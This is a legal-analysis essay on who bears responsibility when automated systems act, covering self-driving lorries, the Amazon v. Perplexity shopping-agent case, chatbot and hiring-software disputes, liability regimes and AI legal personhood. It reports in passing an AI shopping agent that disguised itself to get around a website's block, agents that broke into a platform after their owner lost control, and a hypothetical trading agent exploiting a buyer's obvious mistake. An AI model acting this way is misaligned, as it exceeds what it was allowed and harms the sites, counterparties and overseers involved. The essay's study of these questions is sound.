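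Manufacturers also have some choice over whether their system is classed as supervised or self-driving. A company with a very capable system can continue to require supervision and never apply for authorisation, which leaves its customers with the driver's liability. British marketing rules prevent the company from calling such a system self-driving, but it can still sell one so smooth that hardly anyone will keep supervising it.

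### Is the machine operator a fiction?

A critic of the Texas rule can say that calling the system the operator obscures the role of the company that wrote the software, released it and profits from it. The system can't pay a fine or explain itself to a judge. A statute under which the machine "is the operator" also gives official support to the blame-shifting that Timaite and Castelle warned about. If a newspaper reports that the automated driving system broke the law, readers may not ask who decided to put it on the road.

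The reply is that a rule can't be enforced unless somebody has broken it. If the law says that an operator must stop at a red light and the vehicle has no operator, an officer who sees it drive through has no offence to ticket. Naming the machine as the operator fills this gap, and a second rule can then send the ticket to a company. Doing without a machine operator wouldn't remove the fiction, because under the 2017 law a company that owned the systems in 1,000 lorries could be operating vehicles in 1,000 places at once. The new wording at least identifies what was steering. A functionalist might call it literally true, and someone who thinks machines are only tools can accept it as a convenient label, since neither has to conclude that the system deserves blame.

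The reply succeeds only if the second rule applies to someone who can do something about the driving. Texas law doesn't guarantee this. For a Level 3 lorry, the ticket rule doesn't make anyone responsible, so the critic is right. For a Level 4 lorry that a haulage company has bought, the ticket may go to the company, which can stop using the lorry but can't repair the software. Britain and California both direct enforcement at the manufacturer or developer, which is usually better placed to prevent the next crash.

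A traffic fine that would worry a lorry driver may also be too small to matter to a company with a large fleet, and it records only what the vehicle did. If managers knew that the software missed stationary cars and said nothing, they committed the serious wrong, and a charge against an imagined driver, whose state of mind nobody can prove, does not address it. The British Act covers some of these cases through separate offences of giving false safety information or withholding it, with an aggravated version when somebody dies or is seriously injured. Senior managers can also be liable. According to the Department for Transport, the commissions had found that existing offences, including corporate manslaughter, left gaps.

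If the manufacturer was candid about a risk that turned out badly, the commissions wanted the regulator and the company to resolve the matter with an emphasis on learning from it. This is probably the best way to prevent another death. But some respondents to their review warned that the public wants bad driving punished as a crime and is unlikely to accept a machine that drives like a dangerous human. The family of the man in the stationary car would learn that the lorry had committed an infraction, and perhaps that the regulator had suspended its authorisation. Danaher's retribution gap would remain, because nobody would be on trial.

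## Whose act it is when a software agent deals with others

The Texas legislature wrote a definition that makes an automated driving system the "operator" of a lorry. But when software shops, answers customers or screens job applicants, courts mostly have to apply older laws about what a person, a party or an employer does. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a US appeals court had to decide who enters a shop's website when an AI agent does the shopping.

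### How the shopping assistant worked

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Suppose a customer, Priya, tells it to buy four printer cartridges on Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of her browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers work out the next step, such as clicking on a product, and send back instructions, which her browser carries out. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that Perplexity's servers do not communicate directly with Amazon's, since everything passes through the user's computer.

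The Assistant also shops from Priya's account. The technology blog Educated Guesswork points out that an AI agent sharing a person's passwords and cookies (the small files a website uses to recognise a visitor) is "basically the user". An order from the Assistant can therefore look to Amazon just like one Priya placed by hand. The agent can use the passwords and cookies without the company that runs the model seeing them.

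In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity's browser, Comet, misidentified itself as Google Chrome. Amazon said it had blocked Comet's AI, and that within 24 hours Perplexity had released a version that got around the block. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

Perplexity defended itself in public by comparing the Assistant to a worker, saying that software used to be a tool like a wrench but is now "becoming labor: an assistant, an employee, an agent" (quoted in AI Central's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity Over AI Shopping Assistant*). In court it argued that only its users had accessed Amazon's servers (SiliconANGLE, *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon*, 2026). These arguments are hard to reconcile, because an employee who goes to a shop for you enters the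 shop himself.

### The injunction and the appeal

On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in California, Maxine Chesney, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a court order that applies until the case is decided. She thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, even if Amazon's customers had. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision against a company that had sent messages through Facebook with users' permission. The injunction never took effect, according to Ballard Spahr (2026), because the courts kept it on hold during Perplexity's appeal.

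On 4 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside. Its reasoning on the federal law was roughly this:

1. The law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and "whoever" means a person, which includes a company.
2. To access a computer is to enter the computer system itself.
3. However advanced the Assistant is, it is "a tool, not a person", so it can't be the one who accesses anything.
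4. Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's, whereas the user's computer did.
5. So the user accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

The outcome depends on the fourth step, though the third attracts the most attention. If the Assistant is a tool, it could be Priya's tool, Perplexity's or both. Perplexity's servers chose each click, and Priya may have been doing something else at the time. The court picked Priya because the requests came from her computer.

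The court dealt with earlier cases in the same way. According to Ropes & Gray (2026), the *Power Ventures* court had focused on authorisation and assumed, with little analysis, that Power Ventures itself accessed Facebook. Power Ventures' own systems had communicated with Facebook's. In a later case, *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a browser extension merely collected data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer, and the court found no access by BrandTotal. The Assistant did much more than that extension, but it also worked through the user's machine.

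The court also cited the rule of lenity, under which judges read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's reading could make criminals of ordinary people who use an AI-assisted browser. Treating users as the ones who accessed the site is an odd way to protect them. It works only if breaking Amazon's rules about AI agents doesn't make a customer's own access unauthorised. In a comment on McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring the same claims against users.

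The court's reasoning on the Californian law is less convincing. That law also covers a person who *causes* the access, and the court again decided that this was the user. But Priya's browser moved from page to page because Perplexity's servers sent it instructions to do so. Her request also caused the access, but an event can have several causes, so the court didn't have to choose between her and Perplexity.

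### An assistant that ignores its instructions

The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It decided only the likely outcome at trial on the evidence so far, and only on the meaning of "access". It did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, and it left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. Cooley notes that the result might also change if a company had more control over its AI agent or if the company's servers contacted the website directly.

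The ruling fits the simplest case well, in which Priya names the shop and the product and the Assistant buys it. Suppose instead that she tells the Assistant to buy the cartridges anywhere except Amazon, and it buys them on Amazon because they are cheaper there. Under the court's test, her computer entered Amazon's system. But the law requires intentional access, and Priya had ruled Amazon out. The Assistant can't have accessed Amazon because it isn't a person. If access requires direct communication, Perplexity can't have either. So nobody has intentionally accessed Amazon's computers, although the software went there on somebody's instructions.

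If Priya has told her assistant to reorder ink whenever she runs low, it is reasonable to treat its later visits to Amazon as hers, because she asked for them in advance. But if Perplexity switched on automatic reordering by default and she never noticed, the visits reflect Perplexity's choice more than hers, even though they come from her computer. A court could treat this as the greater control by the company that the Ninth Circuit left undecided.

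The test also gives different results for products that seem identical to their users. If Perplexity moved the browser to its own servers, Priya could type the same words and receive the same cartridges, but Perplexity might then be the one accessing Amazon. That distinction makes some sense in a law against breaking into computers, where it matters who gained access, but it is a poor guide to who should be responsible for the purchase.

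### The case after August

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026) quotes Amazon's complaint that the ruling "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" for AI agents. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. The lawsuit continues in the lower court.

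Amazon has since relied more on contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The ruling depends so heavily on how the Assistant works that it may not help Perplexity much if Amazon can prove the court was wrong about those details.

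At about the same time, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon told Muse's users that access by an unauthorised AI agent violated its Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". It also objected that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

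As the message shows, the Ninth Circuit's reasoning implies that if the user is the one who visits Amazon, the user is also the one who breaks its rules. A website can sue a technology company directly for breach of contract if the company itself has agreed to the website's terms. Ropes & Gray cite hiQ, which collected data from LinkedIn. It won an important ruling under the hacking law but later accepted a $500,000 judgment against it, after a court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. If only the company's customers have agreed to the terms, the website may have to either sue them or find another claim against the company.

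### Why software is not a legal agent

Perplexity's comparison with an employee suggests another way to approach these cases. The law has long had rules about people who act for others, and the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006) sets out the US version. Suppose Priya sends a friend, Sam, to buy four cartridges, and he orders forty. She may be bound by his order in any of three ways:

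- **Actual authority.** Sam reasonably believes, from what Priya has told or shown him, that she wants him to place this order. He has no such belief about forty cartridges.
- **Apparent authority.** The shop reasonably believes that Sam may place the order, because of something Priya did. If she has told the shop to accept whatever Sam orders, she is bound even though she privately told him to buy four.
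- **Ratification.** Priya finds out what happened and accepts it, for instance by deciding to keep all forty.

The *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, and says that a program can be neither a principal nor an agent in this legal sense. A language model may be able to work out what Priya wants, so a functionalist might say it can at least imitate the belief that actual authority requires. But legal agency also requires the agent's consent, and creates duties such as loyalty. If Sam claims an authority he doesn't have, the shop can usually sue him. The Assistant has no money and owes nobody anything, which is also why it could not make a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense.

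Calling the Assistant an instrument can make Priya's position worse. If a shop knows that Sam may buy only four cartridges, it can't hold Priya to an order he places for forty. But an instrument has no authority to exceed, so if the Assistant orders forty from her account, the order looks like her own. In most cases the result would be the same under agency law, because by letting the Assistant use her account she gives Amazon good reason to think that its orders are hers. The difference matters when the seller has reason to be suspicious, perhaps because Priya has never bought more than two cartridges at a time. Under agency law, the outcome would then depend on whether the seller reasonably believed that the Assistant had authority to place the order. If the Assistant is only an instrument, Priya has to rely on the law on mistakes.

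### Contracts that machines make

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which every US state except New York has adopted, confirms that machines can make contracts for people. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts without an individual reviewing what it does. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew about it or looked at the terms. An electronic agent is not an agent in the legal sense. The official comments describe it as a tool and hold whoever uses it responsible for the results. They also allow for future programs that act autonomously, not just automatically, and leave courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

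Under the Act, if Priya accidentally types "40" on a shop's automated website, and the website gives her no chance to prevent or correct the mistake, she can cancel the order. She must tell the shop promptly, return the goods as the shop reasonably asks, and not have benefited from them. But this rule protects an individual who makes a mistake when dealing with someone else's machine, so it doesn't clearly help Priya if she asks for four and her own software orders forty.

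The UN Commission on International Trade Law's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) comes closer to covering this situation, though it binds nobody until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, what an automated system does counts as the act of the person who uses it for that purpose. But the other party can't rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Priya would probably be bound by an order for five cartridges, but might not be bound by an order for four thousand, since any seller should realise that a home user didn't expect it. The model law thus treats the system as an instrument, but gives its user some of the protection that a person acting through a human agent gets from limits on the agent's authority.

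It is harder to say what a seller should have realised when a machine also does the selling. Singapore's highest court faced this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using a program. The programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set the program to quote 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency, if it could not get enough market data. The normal price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine cut off the data. Quoine's system automatically began closing some customers' positions and bought ether for them at B2C2's price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

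Quoine argued that the trades were void because its customers had bought by mistake and B2C2 knew it. The programs could not know anything, and no human at B2C2 was watching, so the court looked at what Boonen knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. It asked whether he had set the price knowing that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept it, and intending to exploit the mistake. Most of the judges found that he had not. He had chosen an extreme price mainly to protect B2C2 if data ran out. The trades were therefore valid, and Quoine had broken its contract by reversing them.

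One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, because nobody deliberately pays 250 times the market price.

The majority's approach suits a program that always does the same thing in the same circumstances, because the programmer has effectively made the decision in advance. It is less suited to a trading agent built on a language model. Suppose such an agent sees the same offer, writes in its reasoning that the buyer must have made a mistake, and accepts quickly before anyone notices. Its programmer may never have thought about the price of ether, so on the majority's test B2C2 would again not know about the mistake. A company could then profit from obvious mistakes by using software that recognises them and making sure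 that its staff don't. Mance's test avoids this because it doesn't depend on who or what was paying attention at the time. Its drawback is that a trader can't be sure a bargain is final until somebody has looked at it.

### The airline's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was a simpler case. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the answer linked to a page where the airline said it didn't give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets and applied, and the airline refused him the reduction.

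Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure its answers were accurate. It also found that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another, and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars.

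Air Canada's argument would have failed even if the chatbot had been a person, because a company is usually responsible for what its staff tell customers. The tribunal could therefore attribute the chatbot's answer to the airline without deciding whether the chatbot was more like an employee or a leaflet.

A company still doesn't have to honour everything its chatbot says. Moffatt won because he reasonably relied on a plausible answer. If the chatbot had offered him free flights for life, he could hardly have claimed that he reasonably believed it. If his own AI assistant had misread Air Canada's correct page, the airline would not have told him anything false.

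### The vendor that screened applicants

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a business was again using the software, but a different company had supplied it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software. All of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination.

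US employment discrimination laws apply mainly to employers, but they define "employer" to include an employer's agent. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley proceed with his claim that Workday was such an agent. If his allegations were true, employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting some applicants and putting others forward. She distinguished this from software that mechanically applies criteria an employer has set. She also thought it should not matter whether a person or a machine read the applications, because otherwise employers could avoid much of discrimination law by using software.

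Under this theory, the legal agent is the company Workday, which does its work through the software. This avoids the difficulties of treating a program as an agent, since a company can consent to a task, owe duties and pay damages.

In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday's system since September 2020. Workday had told the court that employers used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period. In July 2025 she expanded the group to include people whose applications had gone through HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. None of these rulings decided that the software discriminated or that Workday was the employers' agent.

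### Are the differences principled?

| Case | What the software did | Whose act it was | What the court was asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | Shopped through a user's browser | The user's | Who entered Amazon's computers? |
| *Quoine v. B2C2* | Sold at a preset price | The trading company's | Did the seller know that the buyer was mistaken? |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Gave a customer false information | The airline's | Did the airline take reasonable care? |
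| *Mobley v. Workday* | Rejected or recommended applicants | The employers', and perhaps the vendor's | Had the employers delegated hiring to the vendor? |

Much of the difference comes from the questions in the last column. A shopping trip can be both Priya's visit to a website and something Perplexity did for her, just as Davidson's man both turned on a light and alerted a burglar. The laws also have different purposes. Courts read criminal laws narrowly so that nobody goes to prison for breaking a rule they could not have known about. They tend to read discrimination laws broadly so that employers can't escape them by reorganising the work. A court can therefore hesitate to call a company a hacker but readily let an applicant sue one without being inconsistent.

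Each case treats the system's dealings with outsiders as the acts of whoever put it to work, whether that is a shopper, a trader, an airline or an employer. This is close to delegation, except that the law holds users responsible without assuming that the software accepted a task.

Courts are less consistent about the company that supplies the software. Workday could have argued, as Perplexity did, that its customers were using a tool, and that any rejections were the customers' own. Judge Lin instead asked who was selecting applicants. If the Ninth Circuit had asked the equivalent question about Comet, Perplexity would have had a weaker case, because its servers decided every step after the user's request. Conversely, if Judge Lin had asked only whose computers sent the rejection emails, the answer might have depended on how each employer had set up its email.

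Goldman finds the same uncertainty in older cases. In *Cablevision*, a court held that customers made the copies when they pressed "record" on a remote video recorder, although the cable company owned the equipment. In a 2007 case, Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped brokers buy scarce tickets in bulk, even though, as Goldman understands it, the brokers operated the software. He thinks one could reconcile such cases by asking how much the supplier helps its users, but that a supplier could not tell in advance when it would cross "some undefined and currently invisible line".

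Courts could see the line more easily if they started with the decision that the complaint is about. Mobley objects to how applicants were selected, and if Workday's software made that selection in a way the employers didn't choose, Workday bears some responsibility. Amazon has two complaints that are easy to confuse. One is that customers shop through an AI agent, which is the customers' choice. The other is that Perplexity disguised the Assistant as an ordinary browser and got around Amazon's block. If that is true, Perplexity did it, whichever computer sent the requests, and a customer who only wanted to buy something had no part in the decision.

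## Liability and legal personality for AI systems

If the man in the stationary car supported a family, they would need money during the years a court could spend deciding whether Ana, her company, the manufacturer or the lorry itself hit him. The law can give them money without settling that question, because a rule about who pays doesn't have to identify who acted. For example, if a dog bites a child, its owner may have to pay for what the dog did.

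### What the family must prove

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) explains that a negligence claim usually requires proof that a lack of reasonable care caused a foreseeable kind of harm. If Ana was on her phone and could have seen the car, the family can probably prove this against her. A claim against the company or the manufacturer is harder because the family would need to know who approved a two-second warning and what the tests had shown, and the defendants hold those records.

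Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of her work, even if the employer was careful. But the family must still prove that Ana did something wrong. If a van hid the stationary car, she didn't, and the company is not vicariously liable for her driving. To treat the driving system as another employee, a court would need to be able to decide when software drives carelessly. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, asks whether a human professional is the right comparison for a system that is better than people at some parts of a job and worse at others.

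Strict liability applies however careful the defendant was. Common-law courts mostly reserve it for abnormally dangerous activities, which don't include ordinary driving. But German law makes a vehicle's keeper strictly liable when the vehicle's operation kills somebody, so the family would need to prove little more there than how the man died.

Product liability doesn't require anyone to have been careless either, but the family must prove that the lorry was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. Failing to detect one car doesn't prove that, since no driver is perfect. A warning designed to come too late for braking to help is much better evidence of a defect.

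| Type of claim | What the family must prove | If Ana was on her phone and could have seen the car | If she was watching and a van hid the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused a foreseeable kind of harm | Ana pays, and perhaps the company and the manufacturer | The company or the manufacturer pays, if it was careless |
| Vicarious liability | An employee's wrong, committed at work | The company pays for Ana's negligence | Ana's conduct gives them no claim |
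| Strict liability of the keeper, as in Germany | That the lorry's operation caused the death | The company pays | The company pays |
| Product liability | A defect that caused the death | The manufacturer pays, if the lorry was defective | The manufacturer pays, if the lorry was defective |

The Law Commission uses an invented household robot to show how negligence law can leave an injury uncompensated. The robot has passed an enormous number of tests without hurting anyone, but then injures an infant while cleaning, and nobody knows why. The makers can't easily argue that the injury was unforeseeable, because only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, and a machine that shares a floor with an infant might obviously hurt it. But if they took all reasonable precautions, they breached no duty, and the child's parents get nothing. The Law Commission adds that this isn't necessarily a fault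 in the law, since people also cause harm for which nobody is liable. It becomes a fault if it defeats a purpose of liability, such as compensation, and here the parents bear the whole loss from a risk that the makers profited from.

### Two European directives

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. According to the European Parliament's summary, it applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it extends the definition of "product" to software. Ana's lorry already counted as a product, so the change matters more if a separate company wrote the driving software, or if there is no machine, as with an AI system that prescribes medicine. The directive lists component makers and providers of related services among the businesses that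 may be liable, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*.

The directive also helps claimants who can't explain what happened inside the software. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the harm, they need only show that the defect or link is likely. The court must then presume it unless the manufacturer disproves it. The family could therefore rely on the late warning without reconstructing how the software misread the road.

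A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless national law removes this defence. That is harder than showing that it tested the lorry as carefully as other companies would have. But if nobody could have discovered the defect, the family could go uncompensated, so product liability only narrows this kind of gap.

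The directive has two other limits. Only natural persons can claim, so a company can't use it when an AI agent breaks into its systems. It also covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a job that somebody failed to get because screening software was biased. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made it easier to bring negligence claims for such losses. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for trying again. A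 rejected applicant can still sue under national law, but she may have to prove what happened inside the screening software without ever having seen it.

### When the insurer pays first

In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer of an automated vehicle to compensate the victim if the vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The victim does not have to prove that the software was defective or that anyone was careless. The insurer, which has its own engineers and lawyers, can then establish who was responsible, such as the manufacturer, and recover the money from them.

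Fault still matters, because the insurer has to prove a defect or negligence to get its money back. But an insurer that pays for many similar crashes can notice a pattern that one family could not, and it can charge more to insure the lorries involved.

The rule covers only vehicles that the government recognises as able to drive themselves. If Ana's lorry requires her to watch the road, the family must rely on ordinary motor insurance, which generally pays a third party only if the driver was at fault. So if a van hid the car from her, they could get nothing from her insurer and would have to sue the manufacturer. The family is better off if the lorry that killed him was more automated, though their loss and Ana's chance of preventing it are the same either way.

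Interface suggests adapting the British approach to AI agents. It sorts agents into five levels of autonomy and moves liability from users towards developers as the user's control shrinks, with insurers paying first. The principle is sound, but vehicles are easier to insure than software because each one is registered, must be insured, and can be in only one crash at a time. An AI agent may have no identification, thousands of copies of it may make the same mistake at about the same time, and one agent can work at several levels of autonomy in a single task.

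### The defence that California removed

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". An airline, for example, could not argue in a Californian court that its chatbot was responsible for its own answers. Assembly Bill 316 introduced this rule as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026.

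The statute doesn't create a new kind of claim, since Californians could already sue people whose lack of ordinary care injured them (California Legislature, 2025). Defendants can also still use other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. If Ana's lorry had crashed in California, the manufacturer could not have defended itself by saying that the software acted independently, but it could have argued that nobody could have foreseen the error or that Ana's phone was the real cause. The statute therefore stops defendants from blaming the machine instead of its makers, but they can still use Matthias's argument that nobody could foresee what the machine would do as an ordinary defence. Courts will have to distinguish the two arguments, because good lawyers will present the claim that the machine is to blame as a claim about foreseeability.

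Srinivasan (2026) identifies another limit of the statute, which assumes that one party develops a system, another deploys it and a third uses it. When several companies' agents work together, a victim may not know which chain of developer, deployer and user to follow. Srinivasan wants legislators to require records that make the right chain traceable before courts have to improvise.

### Can operating the system be the breach?

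Supervisors pose a special problem for negligence law, which may require them to do something they can't. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, analyses this problem with a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which a person is negligent if she omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

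Suppose that better sensors would warn the drivers of 1,000 lorries earlier. The sensors cost $500 per lorry per year, or $500,000 in total, and would prevent one death a year that a court values at $5 million. The burden is a tenth of the expected loss, so leaving the sensors out is negligent. Under the same formula, Ana was not negligent after the warning, because no effort on her part would have stopped the lorry in time, which makes her burden in effect infinite. Htin makes the same point about a hospital that uses AI to find tumours in patterns of pixels too subtle for human eyes, and then asks a doctor to check the result.

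Under Hand's formula, neither Ana nor the doctor is negligent for failing. Yet Htin also warns that when a law demands oversight that people can't reliably provide, "the mere act of operating the system becomes a constructive breach of duty". These claims are compatible only if they concern different duties. Hand's formula requires only precautions that were worth taking, so it doesn't penalize people for failing to do the impossible. A statute that requires effective oversight may make no such exception, in which case whoever runs the system would break the law by operating it.

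Courts already have a way of deciding when starting an activity is negligent. In *Mansfield v Weetabix*, a 1997 English appeal, a lorry driver crashed into a shop because an illness he didn't know about had deprived his brain of glucose. The court held that he was not negligent, but would have been if he had known of his condition and driven anyway. By this reasoning, someone who switches on Ana's lorry is in breach only if they knew, or should have known, that its supervisor could not do her job. Ana had no way to discover the two-second warning. Her company could have asked about it and read the research on how quickly attention fades. Htin is therefore right that the breach may lie in operating the system at all, but the breach will usually be the employer's, not the supervisor's.

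Htin proposes explicit duties for deployers and developers. A deployer would be negligent if it assigned someone to supervise an AI system without designing the job around human abilities and training that person for the system's failures. If a system caused harm that nobody could explain, the court would presume that the developer was negligent unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Both the developer and the deployer would have to monitor the system after release and report failures, so that everyone could be expected to know about risks that were previously unforeseeable.

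The weak part of Htin's proposal is its reliance on a recognised standard. A developer could rebut the presumption by producing the documents the standard requires, which Htin favours because it gives companies a clear target. But a manufacturer could complete every document and still sell a lorry that warns its driver two seconds before impact. A court should at least be able to ask whether the documents addressed the failure that caused the death.

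### Dogs, foxes and wolves

All these rules need a defendant. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, have proposed a scheme that also covers AI systems without one. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes how they borrow from medieval English law, which treated dogs, foxes and wolves differently according to how dangerous they were and whether they had an owner. The scheme sorts AI systems by the same two questions:

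| Category | Danger | Can an owner answer for it? | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | A city's chatbot for small businesses | The owner corrects mistakes and compensates victims |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | A system that ranks emergency patients | Closer regulation, with the owner liable |
| Fox | Low | No | An open model that thousands of developers have copied and modified | People mostly tolerate it, but a malicious or extremely careless creator may be liable |
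| Wolf | High | No | AI agents that earn money and create more agents | There may be nobody to sue |

New York City's chatbot told business owners that they could take a share of their workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. Ana's lorry would be comparable to a pit bull.

The scheme is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a machine can act. It also separates how dangerous a system is from who owns it, which a scale of autonomy tends to merge. A highly autonomous system whose owner can pay damages is less of a problem for its victims than a simple one that nobody will admit to running.

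The real systems cited as examples of ownerless AI have owners. In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock's example of a fox seems to be MJ Rathbun, whose anonymous operator could have switched it off at any time. Farrar's nearest example of a wolf is the set of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test in July 2026. OpenAI had lost control of the agents but still owned them, and a victim would have had no trouble finding the company.

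Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026) summarises an article that develops the same analogy and distinguishes agents with hidden owners from agents with none. For agents that have an owner, Boddy and colleagues propose a "digital collar" that gives information about the agent's abilities and the person responsible for it. A bank's website could refuse to deal with any agent that lacked one. A collar would have helped the programmer whom MJ Rathbun attacked if websites had checked for collars and they had been hard to forge. An agent that uses its owner's password, as some shopping assistants do, can pass for a human and may never have to show a collar.

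Weinstock gives two reasons to expect systems with no owner. The first is that people will set agents running and forget them, and he compares these agents to stray dogs. Such cases are fairly easy in principle, because somebody started the agent and could be liable for abandoning it. The second is that agents will create other agents through thousands of layers until nobody can connect cause and effect. This is an extreme version of the problem of many hands. Making whoever starts such a chain strictly liable for what it does could deal with some of it, and that rule fails only if investigators can't trace the chain back to its start.

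Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law must first solve the problem of tracing actions, since an AI agent has no body and can copy, split or merge itself. They distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an action to a human, from "thick" identity, which identifies the AI itself as an entity that persists over time. A claim against an owner requires only thin identity, while a claim against the AI requires both.

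Boddy and colleagues propose incorporation for "wolves", their term for agents with no identifiable owner. Such an agent would receive a legal identity, and could use the open network only if it had assets or insurance to pay for the harm it might do. They think wolves might choose this voluntarily to avoid exclusion, much as real wolves are supposed to have domesticated themselves by behaving well near villages. An agent that needs to trade openly might accept, but one that can steal money or use a person's login has less reason to, and is also the most likely to do serious damage. Victims of an agent that stays outside the system would still have nobody to sue.

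Unlike a wolf, which can live in a forest that belongs to nobody, software has to run on a computer that somebody owns or rents. If an agent is dangerous and no owner comes forward, a court could order the company hosting it to shut it down, and could make the company pay for harm that occurs after it has been warned and has done nothing. This would give the victim someone to sue without making the agent a legal person. It is only a partial answer, because the agent might have copied itself elsewhere by then, possibly onto computers it has broken into.

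### Should an AI system be a legal person?

A legal person is anything that can have its own legal rights and duties, which lets it own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Companies are legal persons, and the Law Commission also mentions temples in India and a river in New Zealand as examples. So the status doesn't require a mind, and a court could grant it to a machine without deciding whether machines act in the philosophical sense.

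In his 1992 article *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, who manages property for somebody else's benefit. One objection was that an AI could not compensate the beneficiary if it did the job badly. Solum replied that it could be insured. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to compensate for any damage they caused. A group of experts objected in an open letter that this would be ethically and legally inappropriate, and the idea went no further.

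The Law Commission sets out three reasons for giving AI systems legal personality, without endorsing them. Legal personality could give victims a defendant where they now have none. It could encourage innovation by separating developers' liability from their systems'. It might also encourage systems to behave safely, if they learned to avoid liability. The last reason assumes that losing money would affect what a system does, which *AI Agents are not ready* denies for current AI agents.

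The main objection to making AI systems legal persons is that it could shield manufacturers from liability. Suppose a manufacturer registers the driving system in each of its lorries as a person with £100,000 of its own. After a crash, a court awards the victim's family £1 million against the system. The family receives only £100,000, and the manufacturer keeps what it earned from selling the lorry. The Law Commission calls such a system a "liability shield". A legislature could require every system to carry full insurance, but the family's protection would then come from the insurance, which Britain's rule already provides without making the system a person.

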